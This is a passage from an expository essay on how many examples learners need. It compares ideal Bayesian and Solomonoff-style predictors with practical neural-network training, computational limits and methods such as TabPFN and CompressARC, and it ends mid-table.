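Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, calculated what happens when there are about as many examples as weights. Their formulas are only partly proved, but closely match simulations. For a teacher with one hidden layer, the optimal student goes through two stages. At first it learns the best approximation that uses only single inputs and products of two inputs. During this stage, which they call universal, its error doesn't depend on the detailed distribution of the teacher's hidden weights. Past a certain number of examples, it starts to recover the teacher's individual hidden units, and its error drops. It recovers units with large output weights first, because they affect the labels most.

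In the first stage, the universal error is the lowest that any learner can achieve, and a fast algorithm related to GAMP attains it. In the second stage, practical training can leave the error well above the lowest achievable. Barbier and colleagues used Adam, a common algorithm for training neural networks, to train students on data from teachers whose output weights were all equal, with ten examples per hidden weight. The error fell quickly and then plateaued, although the data were sufficient for a lower error. The number of training steps needed to leave the plateau grew exponentially with the number of inputs.

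The height of the plateau depended on the activation function. It was close to the universal error with a smooth S-shaped function, and about twice the universal error with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The factor of two would be expected if the student settles on a single plausible set of weights. Given the data, the true teacher is another independent draw from the plausible sets, and the squared difference between two such draws is on average twice the variance. A student that averages over all plausible sets has an expected squared error equal to the variance, and one that averages s of them has 1 + 1/s times the variance. This fits another experiment, in which students with five times as many hidden units as the teacher reduced the error to about 1.2 times the universal error. These students still didn't get below the universal error or recover the teacher's units.

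These failures occurred when the output weights took only a few distinct values. When the output weights came from a bell-shaped distribution, Barbier and colleagues saw no clear sign of difficulty, but they call those tests inconclusive and recommend larger ones. They also found that even an ideal student needs more examples per layer when the teacher has more layers. With two hidden layers, a slow sampling algorithm learned the first layer before getting stuck, while Adam stayed at the universal error.

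Other results are more favorable to ordinary training. Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy's *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?* (2022) starts from a theorem that an optimal learner needs roughly W/ε examples, up to a constant factor, to learn a ReLU teacher with W weights to an expected error of ε. Earlier theory suggested that no efficient algorithm could do this for every teacher, even with one hidden layer. Zhu and colleagues drew teachers at random and trained students by stochastic gradient descent, the basic method that Adam refines, with the student's width chosen automatically. The number of examples needed for a small error grew almost in proportion to the teacher's input size and to its width, as it does for the optimal learner.

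Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a result of the same kind for targets that depend on d inputs only through a few weighted sums. Under general conditions, a two-layer network trained one layer at a time learns such a target from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, in about d² steps. No method could be much faster, since reading d examples with d numbers each takes d² steps.

These findings mostly concern growth rates, while the calculations by Barbier and colleagues give the error at a fixed number of examples per weight. A method that always needed three times as many examples as the ideal learner would have the right growth rate but waste two-thirds of its data. Results also depend on the teacher. The lack of a known efficient method for the hardest teachers is weak evidence about typical ones, and even among random teachers, a change in the output weights may determine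 whether training gets stuck. Gradient descent can therefore fairly be called near optimal on some families of targets, up to an unknown constant factor, but not in general.

### What the weight count leaves out

The number of examples a network needs also depends on the prior, so it doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of weights, as W/ε does. Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2022), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, found one prior for deep ReLU teachers under which their bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to the depth and doesn't depend on the width. As with the coefficients that had to be tiny, extra weights require few additional examples when the prior leaves little uncertainty about them.

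A learner also doesn't need the teacher's exact weights to predict well. The rate-distortion function gives the minimum number of bits of information about the teacher needed to predict with a given error. This number is finite, even though specifying a real-valued weight exactly would take infinitely many bits. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) bounds the loss of the optimal Bayesian learner from above and below in terms of this function. The lower bound, which uses the number of bits instead of the number of weights, holds for every learner because no learner has a lower expected loss than the optimal one.

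Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, use a related measure for very wide networks. The measure is minus the logarithm of the probability that a network with random weights fits the target to within a given error, divided by the network's width. It is like a description length per hidden unit. They prove that a Bayesian learner needs only polynomially many examples (a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size) exactly when this measure is also polynomial, and that both hold exactly when a network of polynomial size can compute the target.

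The theorem depends on how the network scales its output. Under another common scaling, the hidden units hardly change during learning. These networks need more than polynomially many examples to learn some parities that small networks can compute. So two networks with the same layers and the same number of weights can differ greatly in sample efficiency because their priors over functions differ. Vaintrob and Hänni don't claim that practical training finds the Bayesian solution.

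### From random teachers to natural data

Photographs and text don't come from a known prior, so there is no optimal curve to compare a real learner with. Using real inputs instead of random ones in a teacher-student test helps only a little. Barbier and colleagues ran one test on MNIST images reduced to 12 × 12 pixels, but a random network still supplied the labels. The theory's predictions matched the results well except when there were few examples. This is evidence about how optimal learning depends on realistic inputs, but the task did not involve recognizing digits.

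In another experiment, the optimal error was lower for inputs with correlated components than for inputs with independent ones. Natural images and sentences have far richer structure, which a good learner might use to learn from fewer examples than any of these calculations suggest.

The bound depends even more on the labels coming from a random teacher. A perceptron with a million random weights contains a million bits, and no learner can recover it from fewer than a million yes/no labels. A useful network with a million weights may compute something much simpler, like the parity network with its 870-bit description. The figure of 1.249 examples per weight is not a lower bound for such a target, because random teachers are almost never that simple. A learner whose prior favored such targets could need far fewer examples, but tests on random teachers wouldn't show its advantage.

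The student in these studies also knows the teacher's design and the exact distribution of its weights, which real learners don't. Someone who trains a network on medical scans, for example, doesn't know what kind of rule produced the diagnoses. Learning the kind of rule takes extra examples, unless earlier data have already supplied it. So neither the 20% gap for the binary perceptron nor the factor of 50 for sparse weights can be used to estimate how far an image classifier or a language model is from the best possible learner.

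## What it costs to compute an ideal prediction

An ideal learner may spend any amount of time on a prediction. No finite amount is enough for Solomonoff's learner, because its predictions are uncomputable, which means no program can produce them. Other ideal predictions are only intractable. A program could produce them, but it would need more time or memory than is practical. The difference matters for sample efficiency because extra examples can sometimes make up for a lack of time, but they can't make an uncomputable prediction computable.

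### A sequence that defeats any given program

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn induction into a formal logic. Sterkenburg reduces the argument to two requirements for a universal prediction method: it should eventually recognize every computable pattern, and it should itself be computable. Putnam showed that no method can meet both.

The proof uses the same kind of sequence that Solomonoff's predictor failed on, in which each symbol is the one the predictor gave the lower probability. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, because a program can print it by running the predictor at each step. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol, while another predictor could use that program to get every symbol right.

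For example, the prequential rule for coin flips gives heads a probability of (h + 1/2)/(m + 1) after h heads in m flips. If ties go to tails, the construction produces tails, heads, tails, heads and so on. The rule gives these symbols probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/8, and it never adapts to the alternation because it only counts heads. If a test for alternation were added to the rule, the construction would produce a different sequence that the new rule also predicts badly.

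Solomonoff's predictor is exempt from this argument only because it is uncomputable. M(x) itself is easy to approximate by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to the estimate once it has printed x. The estimate never falls, and it approaches M(x) from below. But a prediction is a ratio of two such numbers, and because the estimates of both can keep rising, the estimated ratio can move either way.

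Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no program can approximate these predictions from below. Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof. If a program could produce rising estimates that converge to the predictions, we could use it to build a sequence. We would write ones until an estimate put the probability of another 1 above 1/2, which must happen eventually because the predictor learns the sequence 111…. We would then write a 0 instead, go back to writing ones, and repeat. The predictor would be badly wrong infinitely often on this computable sequence, which contradicts Solomonoff's theorem. Rescaling the predictions to sum to one doesn't help, because rising estimates of both probabilities would then also give falling estimates of each, which would make the predictor computable.

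The ideal prediction is limit computable, which is weaker than being computable. A program can produce a series of guesses that converges to it, but no one can tell when a guess is close. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants to use the predictions must stop the series at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

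### Strong predictors must be complex

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked how much a computable predictor could achieve with unlimited time and data. He defined a predictor as learning a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. A program can print Putnam's sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a fixed instruction to reverse its predictions. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n bits must itself have a complexity of at least n bits minus a constant.

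Legg also constructs a predictor that comes close to this minimum, with about n + 2 log2 n bits. Most of these bits encode the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed enough symbols, and then it can ignore the rest. Without the count, it could not tell a slow program from one that will never print again.

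A simple predictor can learn complex data. One that always predicts 0 learns a sequence of a million random bits followed by zeros, because it makes no errors once the zeros begin. Only sequences that take extraordinarily long to compute require complex predictors. Legg proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. After n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and uses the first one that matches the data to predict the next symbol. For n = 100, that takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps for one prediction.

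Legg's theorem doesn't require a complex predictor for any data that a physical process could produce in a reasonable time, but the simple predictor is far too slow to use. Legg notes that the construction also works when complexity includes running time. For example, a predictor that takes one second per symbol fails on some sequence that another program can print in barely more than one second per symbol.

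We can't identify the strongest predictors by mathematical proof either. Suppose a proof showed that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then search through all proofs and print the first such predictor it found. This program needs only a constant number of bits plus about log2 n bits to state n, but any such predictor must have a complexity of at least n. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that the limit is reached at an n of around 1,000 bits.

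### No sample bound for computable universal learners

A guarantee that a learner will eventually succeed doesn't limit how many examples it needs. Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, studied that number for learners that must handle every computable yes/no rule. The inputs are bit strings drawn at random from an unknown distribution, and the labels come from an unknown program that always halts. No fixed number of examples is enough for all such rules, so the learner may keep asking for more and decide when to stop. It must then output a hypothesis that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has error below ε, whatever the rule and distribution.

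Such a learner exists. Number all programs, and accept program i if it labels m(i) random examples correctly, where

m(i) = (2 ln i + ln(1/δ) + ln(π²/6)) ÷ ε, rounded up

If ε and δ are both 1%, the first program must label 511 examples correctly to pass, the thousandth 1,892 and the millionth 3,274. These numbers rise just fast enough to keep the total chance of accepting a bad program below δ. The learner runs all the tests in parallel, because a program that is still running might never finish. It outputs the first program that passes.

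Testing programs in parallel can use more examples than necessary. Suppose program 1,000 is the true rule but runs very slowly. While it runs, the learner starts testing later programs, which require more examples. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that determines whether a program will ever halt on a given input. A learner with one could test the programs one at a time and skip any that would never halt on an example. It would stop at program 1,000 or earlier, after at most 1,892 examples, whatever the distribution.

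Soloveichik proves that no computable learner has a guarantee of this kind, even if the guaranteed number is allowed to depend on the target. For every computable universal learner, there is one target such that, for any ε, δ and m, some distribution of inputs makes the learner draw more than m examples with a probability arbitrarily close to 1 − 2(δ + (1 − δ)ε). This probability is about 96% when ε and δ are both 1%.

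Like the proof of the VC lower bound, this one begins with d points labeled by coin tosses, so a learner is wrong on average about half of the points it hasn't seen. If d is much larger than m, a learner that usually stopped after m examples would violate its error guarantee. So for at least one labeling of the d points, the learner must usually use more than m examples. With m at a million and d at a billion, the probability that it does is already 96%.

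So far the bad labeling changes with m, so a bound that depends on the target could also change with m. The last step puts all the bad labelings into one target. Each input string encodes values of ε, δ, m and d, together with the position of one point among d. To label the string, the target program simulates the learner on every labeling of the d points and every series of m examples. It finds the labeling most likely to make the learner draw more than m examples, and returns the label it gives to the encoded point. This takes finite time because the learner is computable. The same target is therefore hard for every m, and only the distribution has to change. No target program can simulate the learner that uses the halting oracle in this way, because that learner isn't computable.

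This means that any general-purpose program has some targets for which no finite number of examples is enough under every distribution, so these numbers can't define a universal minimum. The learner with the oracle has a finite number for every target, but that number depends on how the programs are listed, and nobody can build the learner.

The theorem is much less relevant to realistic data, because the hard target is extremely slow to compute. With a billion points, computing a single label means simulating 2^1,000,000,000 labelings. If the learner knew a limit on how long the true rule takes to label an input, it could test programs one at a time and reject any that exceeded the limit. The bound m(i) would then also apply to a computable learner. A finite minimum is therefore possible for a restricted class of targets, but the tests might take far too long.

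### A generator with a 256-bit seed

Time limits can seriously hinder prediction even when everything is computable. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. It is secure if no fast program can distinguish its output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, the machine-learning library JAX generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

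Suppose a learner knows the generator but not its 256-bit seed, and predicts the output one bit at a time. The ideal learner gives all 2²⁵⁶ seeds equal weight, so its total log loss can't exceed 256 bits. Each output bit rules out about half of the remaining wrong seeds. The expected number of wrong seeds that still fit is about one after 256 bits and about one in a million after 276, so from then on the ideal learner predicts almost perfectly. Solomonoff's predictor, which doesn't know the generator, could lose additional bits, but at most the length of the generator's program, up to a constant.

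The ideal learner's calculation is finite, but it has to check about 10⁷⁷ seeds. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ seeds per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. If the generator is secure, no fast learner can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance, because a program that did could also distinguish the output from coin tosses. A fast learner's loss therefore stays near one bit per symbol. After a million output bits, its total loss is about a million bits, compared with at most 256 for the ideal learner, and another million examples would not improve its predictions.

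Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. Their existence depends on that of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no fast program can invert except with negligible probability. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (January 2026) still treats the existence of one-way functions as a conjecture. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because if P equaled NP, a fast program could invert any such function. "Fast" here means that running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the seed length, so the security of a particular generator with a 256-bit seed is a further assumption. Breaking one generator would not refute the conjecture, which requires only that some one-way function exists.

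Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, review results showing that one-way functions, the basis of secure cryptography, exist exactly when no fast algorithm can do universal prediction on average. "On average" means that the algorithm succeeds on most sequences when another fast program has chosen the source at random.

### Searching through programs

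The most direct way to make an ideal method computable is to search through all programs under a time limit. Leonid Levin described an efficient version in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check. His search runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of L bits a share of about 2^(−L) of the time. If the best program for the problem takes T steps, the search finds a solution within roughly

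2^L × T steps

The factor 2^L doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so theorists call it a constant. For a 20-bit program it is about a million, and for a 100-bit program about 10³⁰.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, use this factor to explain how past data can help a solver. If a problem comes with a checker, such as a test for a piece of code, a solver can eventually find a solution without data by trying every candidate. Data can still speed up the search by giving useful programs shorter descriptions. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the best possible speed-up equals the number of bits of algorithmic information that the data share with the solution, so each relevant bit halves the search time. If past data reduce the description of a solution from 100 bits to 40, the search becomes about 10¹⁸ times faster.

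Achille and Soatto also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up can't exceed the complexity of the process that generated the data. A simple source is easy to learn under Solomonoff's bound, but because it is simple, learning it can do little to speed up later searches. They warn that a model with enough computing power could solve problems by brute force without learning anything reusable, and they prefer to measure success per unit of time.

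Random guessing doesn't reduce the expected number of steps. A program could guess 56 bits of the generator's seed and search through the other 200. Each attempt would take up to 2²⁰⁰ steps, but only one in 2⁵⁶ would succeed, so the expected total is still about 2²⁵⁶. Achille and Soatto therefore measure the time of a random process by dividing the length of a successful run by its probability.

Their theorems assume that the solver can check its answers. A learner predicting the labels of new cases can't do this, so it needs examples to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Nakkiran, 2021) adapts Levin's idea to this problem. Given n labeled examples, the method takes the first log n programs in a list of all programs and runs each as a learning algorithm on 99% of the data for a limited time. It then tests the resulting predictors on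 the remaining 1% and keeps the best.

For any fixed distribution and any other algorithm that runs within the time limit, this learner eventually does almost as well as that algorithm would with 99% of the data. With n examples, the extra error is at most about 15 × √(log log n ÷ n), which is roughly two percentage points when n is a million. The learner's total running time exceeds the limit by a modest factor.

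But "eventually" can mean after an enormous number of examples. The learner includes the kth program only when the number of examples, n, exceeds eᵏ. A 20-bit program is about the millionth on the list, so n would need more than 430,000 digits. Nakkiran calls the method useless in practice and argues that if an impractical algorithm already has the best long-run rate of improvement, such rates are a poor measure of progress in learning. Nakkiran's learner keeps to a time limit, so its generality requires more examples instead of the extra time that Levin's search needs.

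### Universal prediction in polynomial time

In his 1964 paper, Solomonoff suggested reducing the computation by counting only programs that finish within t steps. The length of the shortest program that prints x within this limit is the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of x. It is computable, but the obvious method still requires trying exponentially many programs.

Hirahara and Nanashima prove that an efficient way to approximate this quantity would be enough for efficient universal prediction. More precisely, they assume a fast algorithm whose estimate always lies between the unrestricted complexity and the time-bounded one, apart from a small logarithmic term. Suppose a random program with an s-bit description generates the data in t steps. Their predictor must come within ε of the true probabilities at all but a share δ of the positions. It can do this with a number of observations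 of order

s ÷ (ε²δ)

Every universal predictor, however slow, needs on the order of s/ε² + s/δ observations. If δ is held fixed, the number needed by a fast predictor grows at the same rate, so it would need at most a constant factor more observations than a slow one.

The running time of this version grows as t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ, so it quickly becomes impractical for small δ. A second version avoids this but needs many more observations. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the part of the formula for the number of observations that depends on them is 10¹¹, up from 1,000 in the first version. The number of observations also grows with the square of the length of each symbol.

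The assumption is also very strong, because it implies that one-way functions don't exist, which contradicts the assumption behind the generator example. If it were true, the predictor could learn the output of any efficient generator from a number of observations proportional to the length of the generator's program plus its seed, and most cryptography would be insecure. The theorem is best read as evidence that fast universal prediction is hard because short, fast programs are hard to find, rather than because it requires more data.

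Hirahara and Nanashima also construct a predictor that needs no unproved assumption. It treats all but the last few bits of the past as a reference text that programs may read. It then generates random programs until the output of one starts with those last few bits, and predicts the next bit of that output. Up to a constant factor, a random program matches ten given bits at least once in about 1,000 tries, so the search is fast. The method predicts the next bit of a source to any fixed accuracy whenever some polynomial-time algorithm can. Hirahara and Nanashima expect it to be too slow in practice, though, because the universal machine adds a huge constant factor.

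They prove that efficient prediction of this kind is possible exactly when time-limited programs can compress the data well block by block, using the earlier blocks as a reference. This result connects their theory with the prequential codes that Blier and Ollivier measured on image labels.

### When more examples make up for less time

A fast learner fails on a secure generator however much data it has, but in other cases it can succeed with more data than an ideal learner would need. Decatur, Goldreich and Ron study this trade-off between time and information in *Computational Sample Complexity* (1999). The computational sample complexity of a class of tasks is the number of examples that a polynomial-time learner needs, while ordinary sample complexity places no limit on the learner's time.

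A toy problem shows how many more examples a fast learner can need than an ideal one. In this problem, a secret 256-bit seed determines the label of every input. Nearly all the labels look random to anyone without the seed, but one in a thousand reveals one of the 256 bits, chosen at random. An ideal learner can work out the seed from fewer than 300 of the random-looking examples. A fast learner has to wait for the revealing examples, and seeing all 256 bits takes about 1.6 million examples on average. It could stop a little earlier and find the last few bits by trial and error, but it would still need thousands of times as many examples as the ideal learner. The gap would be larger if the revealing examples were rarer.

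Decatur and his co-authors prove that such classes exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. According to Goldreich's (2003) summary, the gaps can be arbitrarily large and also occur when the learner chooses its own inputs or when some labels are wrong. *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning* finds a similar gap for decision lists (chains of if-then tests), within a logarithmic factor of the largest possible. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives trade-offs from the hardness of NP problems instead of cryptographic assumptions.

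These proofs show that a lower bound for learners with unlimited time can be far too optimistic for learners with limited time. They don't show how often this happens, because they use classes designed to hide information. Learning a binary perceptron, with its gap between 1.249 and 1.493 examples per weight, is a less contrived task, and so is finding which few bits of a long input determine a parity label. The evidence for a gap in these tasks is mainly that nobody has found a better fast algorithm. A statistical-computational gap is the range of data sizes in which the data suffice but no known fast algorithm succeeds. A new algorithm could shrink such a gap, but a gap that follows from a cryptographic assumption can close only if the assumption is false.

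### Structure that a bounded learner can extract

If a learner's time is limited, some regularities in its data are indistinguishable from noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines a way to separate the two. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

length of the program + expected log loss on the data

This is a two-part description length with a time limit. The first term, the length of the chosen program, is the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure a learner with this much time can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains unpredictable to that learner.

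Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any program can. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly the same entropy and epiplexity for a learner that has to answer within a day, but an ideal learner with unlimited time would find only 256 bits of randomness in it.

The paper also reports measurements on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own state and its two neighbors' states. Language models learned to predict a 64-cell row after 48 steps, given its starting state.

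| Rule | What happened in training | Estimated entropy | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Loss quickly reached its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Loss did not improve | High | Low |
| 54 | Loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

There are only 256 rules of this kind, so an ideal learner that knew the setup would need at most eight bits to identify any of them. For the trained networks, the three rules were very different tasks. A fast program could still succeed on rule 30, where the networks failed, because a direct simulation needs only 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, which takes an ordinary computer a tiny fraction of a second. The measured entropy depends on what training a particular kind of network can find, so it is an upper estimate of how much is unpredictable to all programs with the same time limit.

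Estimates of epiplexity are also uncertain. A more rigorous method than measuring the area under the loss curve is to train a second network on synthetic data from the first and count the bits needed to specify those data. This is usually two to ten times slower and typically gives estimates several times smaller, although both methods tend to rank data sets similarly. Theory does little to determine the absolute values. Assuming one-way functions exist, the paper proves only that epiplexity can grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length, which is far slower than it appears to grow in some natural data.

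Time limits also make the order of the data matter. An ideal learner has the same total loss, up to a constant, whether it predicts x and then y or y and then x. For a fast learner, the two totals can differ greatly if y is a one-way function of x. In one experiment, networks learned to predict the result of eight steps of rule 30 from the starting state as well as possible, but their loss stayed above the minimum when they predicted the starting state from the result. In another experiment, which used records of chess games, placing the final position before the moves made the data harder to predict but raised the estimated epiplexity, because the networks had to learn more about the game to infer which moves led to the position.

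Computation can also create useful training data for a bounded learner. The program AlphaZero was given the rules of chess but no human games, and it reached a superhuman level by training on games it played against itself. An ideal learner that knew the rules would gain nothing from such games, because it could already work out the consequences of the rules, which AlphaZero could not.

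## Learners built to approximate the ideals

Solomonoff's prior can supply training data for a bounded learner. To generate the data, one writes random programs, runs each for a limited time and records what it prints. A network trained on many such outputs can learn to predict new ones, so most of the computation happens during training. Other systems search for a short description of each new task, or spend extra computation on a fixed amount of text.

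### Networks trained on random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Its programs are random strings built from seven instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, change the number in a cell, loop, or print a number. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. The network received only this output and predicted each symbol from the ones before it. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce the log loss, using 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all.

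Since the Bayesian mixture has the lowest average log loss, a network that reached the lowest possible loss on these outputs would predict like Solomonoff's mixture restricted to programs of limited length and running time. Its weights are fixed after training, so it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has read so far, which is called in-context learning.

Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for random programs, so Grau-Moya and his co-authors also trained networks on simpler sources, where the chance of a 1 depends on a varying number of recent bits. For these sources, the context tree weighting algorithm gives the Bayes-optimal prediction. Over 256 symbols, the largest transformer had the same regret as this algorithm, and the largest LSTM (an older design that reads one symbol at a time) came close. The transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times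 the training length, while the LSTMs did better.

Every network had a lower loss on the program outputs than an upper limit calculated from the length of the program behind each sequence. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this limit loose, so beating it doesn't show that the networks were close to ideal. Transformers also did slightly better on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string, after training on program outputs. The clearest evidence about sample efficiency is therefore the match with context tree weighting, which shows that a network can need as few symbols as the ideal learner on sequences like those it trained on.

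Most random programs print uninteresting output. Grau-Moya and colleagues got 137 times as many interesting programs by changing the probabilities of the instructions. The mixture remains universal after such changes, as it does when programs are generated by tossing a biased coin, so universality leaves open which programs to favor.

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train a learner on the output of programs that a second network, the generator, writes in a similar language. Both networks start with random weights. A program earns a high reward if learning from its output would push the learner's weights strongly in the direction they have moved over the second half of training so far. Random bytes push the weights in no consistent direction, and familiar patterns hardly push them at all, so neither earns much reward. Rewarding output that is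 hard to predict would not work, because the generator could add random bytes.

The generator soon found programs for recognizable mathematical sequences, including one by round 512 for the Fibonacci numbers (with each sum reduced to fit in one byte). Among 164 million programs drawn from the fixed prior, the only recognizable family was arithmetic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues estimate that a Fibonacci program would take more than 53,000 rounds to appear that way. Programs from later in the generator's training had higher epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure, and new networks trained on them predicted real text, sound and images better than those trained on earlier programs.

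The self-play learner was never trained on natural data, yet its predictions of text, images and music improved steadily with more computation. Networks trained on the fixed prior improved far more slowly. The self-play learner could also learn several tasks from examples in its input. When the task was to add two numbers, it got the lower four bits of the sum right after about four examples and the upper four after about eight. Networks trained on the fixed prior showed little of this ability.

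These results have limits. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters. Cowsik and colleagues used the loss on real text and DNA to choose training settings, so a little information about natural data influenced the training. Training on sequences from random grammars worked better for text and code, but worse for images and sound. Self-play cannot teach a network facts about the world, such as the name of a river.

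Cowsik and colleagues did not measure how much natural text this training could replace. They report that an earlier project, *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), found that training on random computations can speed up later training on real data. That speedup doesn't show how many fewer natural examples a network would need to reach a given performance.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects to treating such networks as approximations of Solomonoff induction, arguing that ordinary training doesn't create a mixture over programs and that the structure comes from whoever designs the program generator. The paper is right about the source of the structure, but its claim about training concerns what happens inside the network. A network whose loss is close enough to the minimum must predict much like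 the mixture on average, whatever its internal workings.

Even a perfect network would still depend on one particular choice of machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes the ideal form of this kind of training, which would also learn the distribution over machines. That ideal is uncomputable, like Solomonoff's original method. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend investigating to what extent successful network designs have a nearly universal prior before they see any data.

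### A narrower prior for small tables

The same method has had more practical success with a narrower prior. TabPFN is a transformer that predicts missing entries in one column of a table, where each row is a case, such as a patient. Noah Hollmann and colleagues describe its second version in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2025). They generated millions of artificial tables from random networks of cause and effect, hid some of the entries in one column, and trained the transformer to predict them. Given a new table, the trained model reads the rows where the column is filled in and predicts the missing entries without further training.

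On tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN predicted better than earlier methods. With half the rows, it did about as well as CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees, did with all of them. This directly measures the saving in examples, a factor of about two, but only relative to another practical method. The saving also depends on how closely the artificial tables used to train TabPFN resemble real ones. TabPFN's distance from the best possible learner is unknown, because nobody knows the true distribution of real tables.

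### A small average gap can hide large errors

In October 2026, Qian Li and Shang-Hua Teng published the theory that these networks lacked. Their *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* starts from a predictor whose expected total log loss, on sequences drawn from the prior, exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. For a source with prior weight w, the ideal mixture's total squared error is at most ln(1/w). For the approximate predictor, Li and Teng prove a limit of about

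1.1 × (log2(1/w) + η/w)

If the source has a description of K bits, w is roughly 2^(−K), so the approximation can add an error of order η × 2^K. But the average added error over all sources, weighted by the prior, is at most 0.69η.

A proof called the rare-prefix construction shows that the exponential term is unavoidable. It uses a source that always prints the same sequence and has a prior weight of about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. The proof picks a beginning of this sequence to which the mixture also gives a probability q of about 2⁻²⁰. It then copies all of the mixture's predictions, except that for the next N symbols after this beginning, along the same sequence, the copy gives each symbol a probability of 1/2.

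The changes hardly affect the average loss. A sequence drawn from the prior starts with the rare beginning with probability q, and when it does, each changed prediction adds at most one bit of expected loss. The average total loss therefore rises by at most N × q bits. If η is 0.01 bits, N can be 10,485.

On the chosen source, however, the rare beginning always occurs. The copy treats the next 10,485 symbols as coin tosses, although they are determined. Each prediction adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of about 5,240, while the ideal mixture's total stays below 14. Because the source's weight is one in a million, the copy's error there adds just 0.005 to the average.

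The construction needs a source with a beginning whose probability under the mixture is hardly greater than the weight of the source itself. Li and Teng find infinitely many such sources. Each prints m ones, a zero, m patternless bits, and then zeros forever. The number of opening ones gives the length of the patternless part, so none of these beginnings is the start of another. The mixture's probability for each beginning is therefore at most a constant times 2^(−K).

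The altered predictor is contrived, and training would not normally produce errors in this pattern. But a low average loss does not rule them out. A network could be nearly ideal on average and still need thousands of extra examples on a task that its training data rarely covered.

Giving a family of related tasks more weight in training helps, because the limit depends on the family's total share w of the training data. If η is 0.01 bits and the share is one in a million, the term η/w is 10,000 bits. Raising the share to 1% lowers it to 1 bit. If the training data have category labels, one can also measure and limit the gap in each category separately, and the network doesn't need the labels after training.

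The theory is less informative about how many training sequences are enough. Li and Teng prove that the part of the error caused by limited training data falls exponentially with the number of sequences, but the rate in their proof is set by the square of the probability of the rarest possible sequence. For sequences of 100 bits, that square is at most 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the guarantee becomes useful only after more than 10⁵⁹ training sequences. Networks evidently learn from far fewer, for reasons the proof doesn't explain.

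### Compressing one puzzle at a time

A learner can also skip training tasks and search for a short description of the one task it must solve. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) tests this approach on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule, such as "shift every object one pixel to the right", turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid.

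Their system, CompressARC, starts with a new randomly weighted network for every puzzle. The network has 76,000 parameters and turns a block of random numbers into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training adjusts the weights and the distribution of the random numbers to minimize

bits needed to specify the random numbers + log loss on the known grids

This sum doesn't include the missing grid, which the network fills in using whatever patterns helped to describe the known grids briefly. After 2,000 training steps, which take about 20 minutes, the system submits two guesses.

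In one puzzle, the solver must color boxes according to their position in the grid. After 50 steps, the network had reproduced the lines between the boxes. By step 350 it was giving most boxes the right color, and by step 1,500 it made only occasional mistakes. At the end, nearly all the information in its random numbers encoded the positions of the lines and a table matching colors to directions. A person would probably describe the rule in much the same way.

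CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles. The table compares it with other methods listed by Liao and Gu, some of which used different sets of puzzles.

| Method | Data used for training | Puzzles solved | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, an ordinary image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% | Public evaluation |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% | Public evaluation |
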